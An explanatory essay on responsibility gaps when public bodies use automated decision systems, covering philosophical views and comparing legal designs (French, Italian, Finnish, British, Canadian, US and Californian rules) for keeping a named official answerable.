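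Danaher (2016) gives another reason in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. People who suffer harm often want to punish a guilty person, but a robot is not a suitable target and there may be no guilty person behind it. He thinks this retribution gap is much harder to close than a gap in liability. An insurer can compensate victims when nobody is at fault, but they still have nobody to punish. The danger is that people will find a scapegoat. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, people near Phoenix threw rocks at other self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

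Wanting to punish someone does not show that anyone deserves punishment. If Joan's neighbours demand that the agency dismiss her caseworker, the agency should explain why that would be unfair. Its explanation would be more convincing if it could also say who approved the audit schedule.

### Responsibility for taking the risk

The most direct reply to Matthias is that people who deploy an unpredictable system know it is unpredictable, so they are responsible for taking the risk. He partly concedes this in another footnote, where he says a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

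Sparrow considers a military version of this reply. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails when a weapon really chooses its own targets. Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, and argues that commanders can have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm to be responsible for that harm. The artillery comparison fits Joan's agency better than Sparrow's aircraft, because the agency's model has no aims of its own and the agency's head can switch it off.

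However, an agency can be responsible for taking a risk without being to blame for the result. If the risk was reasonable, the agency did nothing wrong by taking it. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this. Bridges sometimes collapse after engineers have taken every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates that without blaming anyone. Simpson and Müller think people can accept similar gaps in responsibility with AI if the technology reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically possible.

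Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but think this reply comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but lawyers still disagree about what reasonable care with AI requires. In Joan's case, the dispute would be over the audits. With monthly updates and two audits a year, about six versions of the model can be used to refuse people between audits. That looks careless if a monthly test would have cost little. If no affordable test would have caught the new pattern, there may be nobody to blame, as may be true when a careful clerk makes an honest mistake.

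### Can the agency itself be to blame?

If no individual is to blame, perhaps the organisation is. The philosopher Christian List argues that organisations can be agents in their own right. He and Philip Pettit have proposed that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A benefits agency that compares several models and buys one seems to meet all three conditions.

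A group's decision can also differ from what most of its members think. Suppose a board will buy a model only if it is accurate enough and staff can check its refusals:

| | Accurate enough? | Can staff check it? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and follows the results, it buys a model that two of its three members would reject. Those two can truthfully say they thought the purchase was wrong, and the member who favoured it could not have made it alone.

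*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a mathematical result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about group decisions like this one. If a procedure never leaves a gap in responsibility and never divides responsibility for different features of the outcome among different people, one person must determine the decision. So a board that shares its decisions has to accept some gaps or divided responsibility. Divided responsibility seems the better choice for a benefits agency, because Joan could hear from one official about the purchase and from another about the audits.

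Thompson does not object to holding organisations responsible, as long as individuals are held responsible too. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally to blame or equally innocent, whatever each of them did. Individual officials also have to carry out any reforms. List's view therefore fills part of the gap, but it is still necessary to look for responsible individuals.

It may also fail when an agency makes decisions faster than its staff can understand them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes this problem in organisations that use many AI agents. If nobody in Joan's agency can judge the reasons for a refusal, it is hard to see how the agency as a whole can. But the agency chose to make decisions at that speed, and it was able to judge that choice.

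List also proposes allowing autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if they can function as moral agents or if someone else has taken on the liability. Joan's agency could meet the second condition without settling whether its model is any kind of agent.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

People sometimes have to answer for harm that was not their fault. Parents may apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they were watching carefully. Trystan Goetze argues that the designers of autonomous systems have a similar vicarious responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sums up the basis for this responsibility as "moral entanglement": the designers' work ties them closely enough to the harm that they should help put it right, even if they do not deserve blame.

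This explains why it would seem wrong for the model's developers not to care that Joan was refused. It is less clear about which of them must act, because a large system may have hundreds of developers who each wrote a small part. It also focuses mostly on designers, while Joan needs an answer from the agency that refused her.

An organisation could instead ask someone to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever autonomous military machines do. Maximilian Kiener thinks this goes too far if it means that people can make themselves blameworthy just by agreeing to be. He thinks they can make themselves answerable, either before or after the harm happens.

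Kiener's version suits a benefits office well. The agency's head could say, "I will answer for every refusal this model makes", and Joan would know whom to ask. But to keep that promise, the head would need records, test results and enough cooperation from the vendor. The scheme also fails if nobody volunteers, unless the agency makes accepting responsibility a condition of the job.

Leaders can also misuse such a promise. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. A head who apologises to Joan should still find out why the model changed.

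### Is there a special gap at all?

Some philosophers think AI has not created a new problem. Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, so losing one leaves others in place. He also emphasises corrective responsibility, which aims to improve future conduct. Peter Königs asks those who defend the idea of responsibility gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would matter. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that much of the debate repeats older disagreements about how feelings such as resentment relate to responsibility.

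*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that systems built to optimise a target cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with people. Designers answer for the system's structure, deployers for where and how they use it, and operators for checking its output. This division of duties is sensible, but it does not disprove Matthias's argument, which itself relies on machines being unable to bear responsibility. The division also works only if operators are able to check the output, which Joan's caseworker could not do.

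The sceptics' argument is stronger when they ask for precision. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful in Joan's case. If someone approved the change to the model but nobody can find out who, the agency needs better records. If no official had the power to stop the monthly updates, the agency would need to change its contract or its rules instead.

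But a problem can be old and still matter, as the problem of many hands does.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are worth having. A tragic choice is one in which every option sacrifices something important. Suppose a hardship fund has enough money for 60 families, but 100 urgently need help. An official who chooses among them may feel guilty for years, even after choosing well.

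Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, delegate it to someone else, or make it themselves and bear the psychological burden. Delegating to another person only moves the burden, whereas a machine can make the decision without suffering for it. In his view, people get this relief only if they accept that some responsibility gaps are good.

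This argument is attractive to the official, but the families who get nothing may want to know that someone considered what refusing them would mean. A person also has to decide whether the machine should favour children, illness or the size of the debt, and so still makes much of the tragic choice. Refusing Joan was not a tragic choice in this sense, because she met the criteria and the agency could have paid her without refusing anyone else.

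*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rejects such gaps in government. It argues that bureaucracies must assign all responsibility for their results to people to keep their democratic legitimacy. Those people must have a reason to avoid punishment and enough discretion to act differently. By that test, Joan's caseworker is the wrong person to hold responsible, because she could suffer for a mistake but had little power to prevent it. Danaher's argument might still justify using a lottery or a program to choose among equally deserving families, if an official answers for the decision to use it.

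### Agency laundering

A responsibility gap is supposed to arise from how a system works, but an organisation can also create the appearance of one. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering", by analogy with criminals who hide the source of their money by mixing it with legitimate income.

In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She could abolish it herself, but she appoints a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it. When the teachers complain, she replies that the committee decided.

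An agent launders its agency, on their definition, when it meets all five of these conditions:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives another person, process or machine a causal role in that area.
3. It presents that person, process or machine as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, it hides how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

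Using an algorithm to influence people is not enough to count as laundering. Uber's app encouraged drivers to keep working by reminding them that they were close to their own earnings goals. Rubel and colleagues do not consider this laundering, because the company openly acknowledged the tactic. They do consider Uber's predictions of higher fares laundering. The predictions drew more drivers to an area, which made the higher fares less likely. Uber's co-founder, Travis Kalanick, had said that "the market is setting the price", although Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the prompts.

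They also think Houston's school district laundered its agency when it used secret scores to dismiss teachers. The district defended the scores as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But the American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers account for only a small part of the differences in test scores. So even a reliable measure of progress might be weak evidence of whether a particular teacher was ineffective, the district's stated reason for dismissals.

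By contrast, Rubel and colleagues do not regard the sentence in *Loomis* as agency laundering, because Wisconsin's Supreme Court required judges to support their sentences with independent reasons. A judge who merely wrote that he agreed with the software would, they say, have laundered his agency. This may be too generous to the Wisconsin rule, since a judge could follow the software's score and find other reasons afterwards. Although Rubel and colleagues recognise this possibility and say that it would hide the software's influence rather than the court's, the explanation would still mislead the defendant.

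In the original version of Joan's case, her agency meets all five conditions. It is responsible for deciding who gets help with rent, it let the score determine the outcome, and it treated the score as reliable. When it told her that the system had decided, it hid its own choice of cut-off and failed to explain why an old record was enough to refuse her.

Whether the more careful agency is laundering responsibility depends on what it tells Joan. If it says that it let the model update itself between audits and that the model learned a false pattern, it is not, even if nobody deserves blame. If it says only that nobody could have predicted the refusal, it may be laundering responsibility. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a toy manufacturer that sells a learning robot without fully testing whether it could knock over a small child. If the manufacturer then says that the robot's learning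 process was too opaque for anyone to predict an injury, it uses the idea of a responsibility gap to hide its inadequate testing.

They leave open whether responsibility gaps really exist, and their definition cannot settle the question because it applies only to morally responsible agents. They also leave open whether someone can launder their agency by accident. An agency head might sincerely, and even correctly, believe that nobody could have foreseen Joan's refusal, but would still have to explain why the auditors came only twice a year.

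## Which institutional designs keep a human decision-maker answerable?

In the more careful version of Joan's agency, the model changed every month but the auditors came only twice a year. A law could have required an official to approve each update before the agency used it, even though philosophers may disagree about whether anyone deserved blame for the lack of oversight. Several governments have adopted rules of this kind, mostly since 2016.

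In theory, the strongest rules put a particular person in charge of a system before it starts running, and make the organisation lose something if nobody can explain a decision. There is some evidence on whether organisations comply with these rules, but very little on whether the rules reduce wrong decisions.

### Five tests

A design keeps a person answerable for an automated decision if it meets five tests:

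1. It identifies the person, by name or by post, before anything goes wrong.
2. The person understands the system well enough to know when to distrust it.
3. The person can refuse or reverse what the system produces.
4. The person's work leaves a record that a court or auditor can check.
5. The person faces consequences for neglecting the job.

To understand a system "well enough", someone at Joan's agency would need to know which records it uses, how often it wrongly refuses people, and which kinds of cases it handles badly. They would not need to understand its weights.

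Different people can answer for different things. Joan's caseworker could answer for reading her file, and the head of the agency for setting the cut-off and deciding how much time the caseworker gets. A design that makes the caseworker answer for the head's choices fails the third test, because the caseworker cannot change those choices.

### Bans on what nobody can explain

In 2018 France amended its data protection law to let public bodies decide more individual cases by algorithm alone. Challengers objected that a self-learning program could rewrite the rules it applied, so officials would no longer know the basis of their own decisions. The Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect, upheld the change that June but set strict conditions.

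The public body must disclose in the decision that an algorithm produced it, and must explain the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If the body cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. When someone appeals to the body itself, it must reconsider the case without relying only on the algorithm. The body must also control the system, including any changes to it, well enough to explain to each person in detail how the system handled their case. A program that revises its own rules therefore cannot be the only basis for a decision unless the body checks and approves the revisions.

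Under this ruling, an agency that refused Joan automatically would have had to approve every monthly update to the model. Freezing the model would remove that problem, but if the model was very complex, the agency might still be unable to explain the refusal to her in detail. The main weakness is that these conditions apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so an agency could try to avoid them by having a caseworker click "approve".

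Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached a similar position in a dispute over teaching posts. In 2016 a ministry program that assigned teachers to posts around the country sent thousands to the wrong place, according to Chiusi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*. Some teachers were assigned to distant provinces even though there were vacancies in the provinces they had requested. The ministry argued that the algorithm simply translated its instructions into mathematics.

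The Consiglio di Stato ruled against the ministry in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), building on a decision from that April. It thought public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate repetitive tasks like the one in this case. But it required that the public body and the people affected be able to learn who made the algorithm, how it works, what it prioritises and which data it uses. Someone must also be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The ministry could not rely on its suppliers' wish for confidentiality, because companies that supply software for the exercise of public power accept that it must be transparent.

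In the earlier case, teachers had proved particular breaches of the law. In December the court held that the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the program had allocated the posts. Under this ruling, an organisation that says nobody can explain its system gives the court a reason to rule against it. The teachers in the case had satisfactory posts by the time of the ruling, and the ministry has stopped using the program.

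*Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026) interprets the Italian cases as requiring a human official to adopt the final decision, with software only assisting. Italy's 2025 law on AI takes the same approach. Article 14, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, makes the person "l'unica responsabile" (solely responsible) for official acts in which a public body has used AI. It also requires public bodies to train their staff and make their use of AI traceable, but they must do all this with their existing money and staff. An official who has to clear ninety letters in a day would be responsible for each one without getting any more time to read the files. The article also does not specify which official is responsible.

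### Officials with a written list of duties

Finland has been more exact about who is responsible, because its constitution makes each civil servant personally liable, sometimes criminally, for the lawfulness of their official acts. Before 2023, agencies struggled to reconcile this with automation. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) reports that the immigration service proposed making the manager of the service answer for all its automated decisions. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as "formal and artificial". The Parliamentary Ombudsman objected on similar grounds to the tax authority's practice of making the "process owner" answer for everything.

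The law that took effect in May 2023 divides the responsibility instead. An agency must record who prepares the system, who tests it, who approves it and who checks the quality of its decisions. It must also document the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful and do not discriminate. Anyone who does this work without being a civil servant carries the same criminal liability as a civil servant, so an agency cannot avoid the law by giving the programming to someone outside the civil service.

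The law allows full automation only when a case needs no individual judgement or an official has already exercised that judgement. The program must follow rules that people wrote, so an agency may not use a trained model to make decisions. Valtiokonttori (2026), the State Treasury, approved a system of this kind in June for compensation claims against the state. The system can decide a claim only where the law and written instructions determine the outcome, and an annex to the approval describes its rules.

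People affected by these decisions can also have a person review them. The transport agency, Traficom, tells people when it has made a decision automatically and passes any request for review to an official. According to Oikeusrekisterikeskus' *Automated decision-making*, people can ask the Legal Register Centre to review an automated refusal, and cases that do not meet the conditions for automation go to a person from the start.

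For the decisions it covers, the Finnish law meets all five tests better than any other design here. But someone still has to decide which cases need no individual judgement, and Mäntylä and colleagues point out that a statute's wording may contain discretion that is easy to miss. The law also covers only automated decisions. The patent and registration office, PRH, has software that drafts decisions for an official, and says this does not count as automated decision-making. Agencies may use trained models to assist officials in the same way. An agency like Joan's, with a scoring model and a caseworker who approves the letters, could therefore fall outside the strictest part of the law.

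Finland may relax the ban on trained models. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice began a study of the legal conditions for using AI in administrative procedure, which is due to run until the end of 2027. *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (Oikeusministeriö 2025) sets out the study's terms. A separate draft bill would let agencies use AI more widely to advise the public, though not to decide cases. The Ombudsman's office commented on the bill in April 2026 (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia 2026).

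No published study appears to show whether the 2023 law has reduced mistakes, or whether prosecutors have charged anyone under it. Criminal liability could make mistakes harder to find. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine, argues that the threat of prosecution discourages people from reporting errors that others could learn from. To avoid this, European aviation law protects staff who report safety problems, unless they acted deliberately or showed serious disregard for an obvious risk. Finland could keep personal responsibility and adopt a similar threshold for punishment.

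British financial regulation also holds named individuals responsible, but mostly without using criminal law. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, a regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

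Regulators have already used the regime against a technology executive. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main supplier adequately. They held him responsible for this even though another company had built and run the platform.

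Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's and came five years after the failure. Penalties of this kind are also rare. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, since firms have an obvious reason to say that to their regulator. But the regime does solve a problem that the Dutch and Australian inquiries faced, because investigators know from the start who was responsible for what.

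### More duties for riskier systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes the duties depend on how much harm a system could do. It has applied to new federal systems since 2020, including those that only recommend a decision. An assistant deputy minister, or someone else the department names, must complete a questionnaire about the system before using it. The answers produce a percentage:

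| Score | Impact level | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | The system alone |
| 26–50% | II | The system alone |
| 51–75% | III | A person must make the final decision |
| 76–100% | IV | A person must make the final decision |

Higher levels also bring stricter duties to explain decisions and have outside experts review the system. The department head must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

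The questionnaire gives departments credit for precautions such as consulting experts and checking data. If they earn at least 80% of the available credit, their risk score falls by 15%. A score of 55% would drop to about 47%, moving the system from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This rewards careful preparation, but departments complete the questionnaire themselves and have a reason to answer generously.

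A department can also decide that the directive does not apply. Canada's immigration department has treated Chinook, a tool that helps officers process visa applications in bulk, as outside the directive because the tool does not make or recommend decisions. In late 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems, while departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments. Many of the 400 do not affect decisions about individuals, so the difference does not prove that departments broke the rules, but it does show how much depends on their own view of which systems the directive covers.

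The directive is an instruction within government, and its sanctions are mostly administrative. The same is true of memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, keep suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. In a further memo in December 2025, the office told agencies to obtain more documentation from vendors of the language models they buy.

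These duties would help with the second and third tests. But the memo applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can try to avoid the duties by calling a score one factor among many, as Houston's school district did. Under an earlier version of the rules, agencies asked for more time to comply for most of the systems they had identified as affecting rights or safety. Waivers can at least be traced to the officer who grants them, but Joan probably could not sue an agency merely for ignoring the memo.

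### Registers and notices

A public register lists the systems that government bodies use, what they are for and whom to contact. Joan may learn from it that a model exists, which the humanities grantees learned only through a lawsuit, but the register cannot make anyone answer for refusing her.

Compliance has been slow where nobody enforces the duty. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, yet it contained only 33 records in January 2025, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The Dutch register had more than 1,000 entries by 2025, although the law did not yet require agencies to use it. No complete list of systems exists, so it is unclear how many are missing from either register.

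New York City provides better evidence, from private employers. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools must have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices. The law applies only if a tool substantially helps to make the hiring decision or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An investigator who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to publish one. In 2025 the state's auditors rechecked 32 companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one problem.

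Australia plans a broader framework for automated government decisions in response to Robodebt. The royal commission recommended that agencies tell people when they automate a decision, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules behind the software. It also recommended that an outside body audit such systems. The government consulted the public on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025, but it does not appear to be law yet. A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information they use.

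Publishing the rules would probably not have stopped Robodebt, since officials kept averaging incomes after a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method.

### Decisions that only a professional may make

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or change care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed health professional competent in the relevant field may make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. Regulators may inspect the software.

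The law lets a program approve care without a doctor's review. This is sensible because quick approvals rarely harm patients, and it leaves doctors more time for the decisions that could. A benefits agency could do the same by paying clearly valid claims automatically and sending every proposed refusal to a caseworker.

A licensed professional has something personal to lose, and can be expected to know the medicine even without knowing much about the software. But similar requirements in other states did not stop Cigna's doctors from refusing claims in batches. California's law is more specific about what the doctor must consider, but it sets no minimum review time. No published study appears to have measured whether wrongful refusals have fallen since the law took effect.

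Italy's 2025 law goes further for judges. Article 15 reserves for them every decision about what the law means, what the evidence shows and what order to make. Under Article 13, lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their work, and their own intellectual effort must predominate. They must also tell clients which systems they use. A client would find it hard to prove that a professional had relied mainly on AI.

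### Making the organisation bear the cost

Other rules leave the organisation to choose its own staff and procedures, but change what happens when it cannot justify a decision.

The simplest design is a duty to keep logs from the start. For Joan's refusal, a useful log would contain the version of the model, the payroll record it used, her score, the cut-off, and when the caseworker opened her file and approved the letter. The agency could then rerun her case, and a court could see how long the caseworker had spent on it. From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since many victims of the Robodebt and Horizon scandals did not get a proper hearing for years. It would be safer to keep a log for as long as someone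 can challenge the decision.

A log is more useful if the organisation also carries the burden of proof, which decides who loses when evidence is missing. In the Horizon cases, the subpostmasters in effect carried that burden. The Italian Council of State placed it on public bodies, holding that they must always prove and explain that their algorithms operate lawfully. If Joan's agency carried the burden, it would lose if it said that nobody could explain her score. It would therefore have a reason to buy a simpler model, or to demand better documents from the vendor, before any dispute began. The risk is that some people would win money they were not owed because an agency had lost a file.

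The law can stop an agency from collecting a debt until a person has reviewed the challenge to it. The US Supreme Court required a version of this in *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), holding that when people ask the Social Security Administration to waive an overpayment, the agency must offer them an oral hearing before it deducts the money from their benefits.

Waiting usually costs a government little. If the shop assistant had really owed the A$5,850 that the Australian welfare department wrongly claimed, waiting six months to collect it would have cost the department A$117 in interest at 4% a year. The full cost is higher because some people who do owe money would spend it or disappear in the meantime. But the rule shifts the pressure onto the agency, which gets nothing until it assigns someone to read the file. The rule helps only those who object, and it would not help Joan, whose agency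 is refusing to pay her.

A law could also extend strict liability from manufacturers to the organisations that use an AI system. This would go further than California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Whether strict liability makes an agency more careful depends on how many victims file claims.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people a year, 3% of them wrongly, and each wrongful refusal costs the person £1,500. A second review of every refusal costs £20 and catches 70% of the mistakes:

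cost of the reviews = 10,000 × £20 = £200,000

harm prevented = 300 × 0.70 × £1,500 = £315,000

The reviews are worth having, but an agency that never pays compensation saves £200,000 by skipping them. If it has to compensate every victim, the reviews save it £315,000 in compensation, which leaves it £115,000 better off after paying for them. If only one victim in five claims, they save it just £63,000, so the agency spends less by leaving the mistakes alone. Nearly two-thirds of the victims would have to claim before the reviews covered their cost. Few people challenge refusals, so strict liability would work better if auditors rechecked a random sample and the agency had to find and compensate the other people affected by any error they discovered.

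Strict liability for public bodies does little by itself to keep any individual answerable, because the body pays with taxpayers' money and nobody has to find out which official was at fault.

### Cost, delay and better machines

All these designs take money or time away from something else. In Hungary, for example, the law gives an authority 24 hours to make an automatic decision, eight days for a simple case handled by an official, and sixty days for a full procedure, according to Mäntylä and colleagues. These limits apply to cases of different difficulty, so they do not measure how much time automation saves. Still, someone who cannot pay the rent may prefer a quick automatic answer with a right to human review, and Hungary gives people five days to ask for a full procedure.

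Symbolic compliance is a more serious objection because it can leave people worse off than having no rule. An agency can complete a questionnaire, publish an entry in a register and name a responsible official, then use all three to defend a system that nobody really checks. Rules are harder to satisfy symbolically if an outsider can test the result. For example, an auditor can recheck a sample of refusals but has no good way to test a statement that human oversight was "appropriate".

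People may also decide worse than the model they replace or supervise. Williams points out that officials act on hunches, can be prejudiced or inconsistent, and are affected by things as irrelevant as football. The research behind the football example found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana imposed longer sentences after the state university's team unexpectedly lost. In a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, using a model to rank New York City defendants by risk could have let judges jail about 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. A ban on trained models gives up gains like these, and the people who would have benefited never find out.

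This is a strong argument against requiring a person to decide every case afresh. It is a weaker argument against making a person answer for the model, because an agency can use an accurate model and still have an official approve its updates, publish its error rate and reverse its mistakes. Kleinberg's result came from a simulation. It also assumed agreement that the aim was to prevent crime and missed court dates, whereas decisions about humanities grants have no such agreed measure.

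The table rates each design as written, for the decisions it covers. "Organisation" means that the consequences fall on the organisation, not on a particular person. The last four designs score poorly on the first three tests because they let the organisation decide whom to put in charge. They would be more effective alongside the Finnish or British rules, which name the people responsible but depend on someone having the records and a reason to pursue those people.

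| Design | Named person | Understands the system | Can refuse or reverse | Leaves a record | Faces consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French conditions | No | Partly | On appeal | Partly | Organisation |
| Italian rulings of 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Organisation |
| Finnish law of 2023 | Yes | Yes | On review | Yes | Yes |
| British senior managers regime | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, but rarely |
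| Canadian directive | Yes | Partly | At Levels III and IV | Yes | Weak |
| US memo M-25-21 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weak |
| Public registers | Rarely | No | No | Partly | No |
| California's rule on medical necessity | Yes | The medicine, not the software | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Logs from the start | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Burden of proof on the organisation | No | Indirectly | No | Indirectly | Organisation |
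| No recovery before human review | No | No | Yes | Partly | Organisation |
| Strict liability | No | No | No | No | Organisation |
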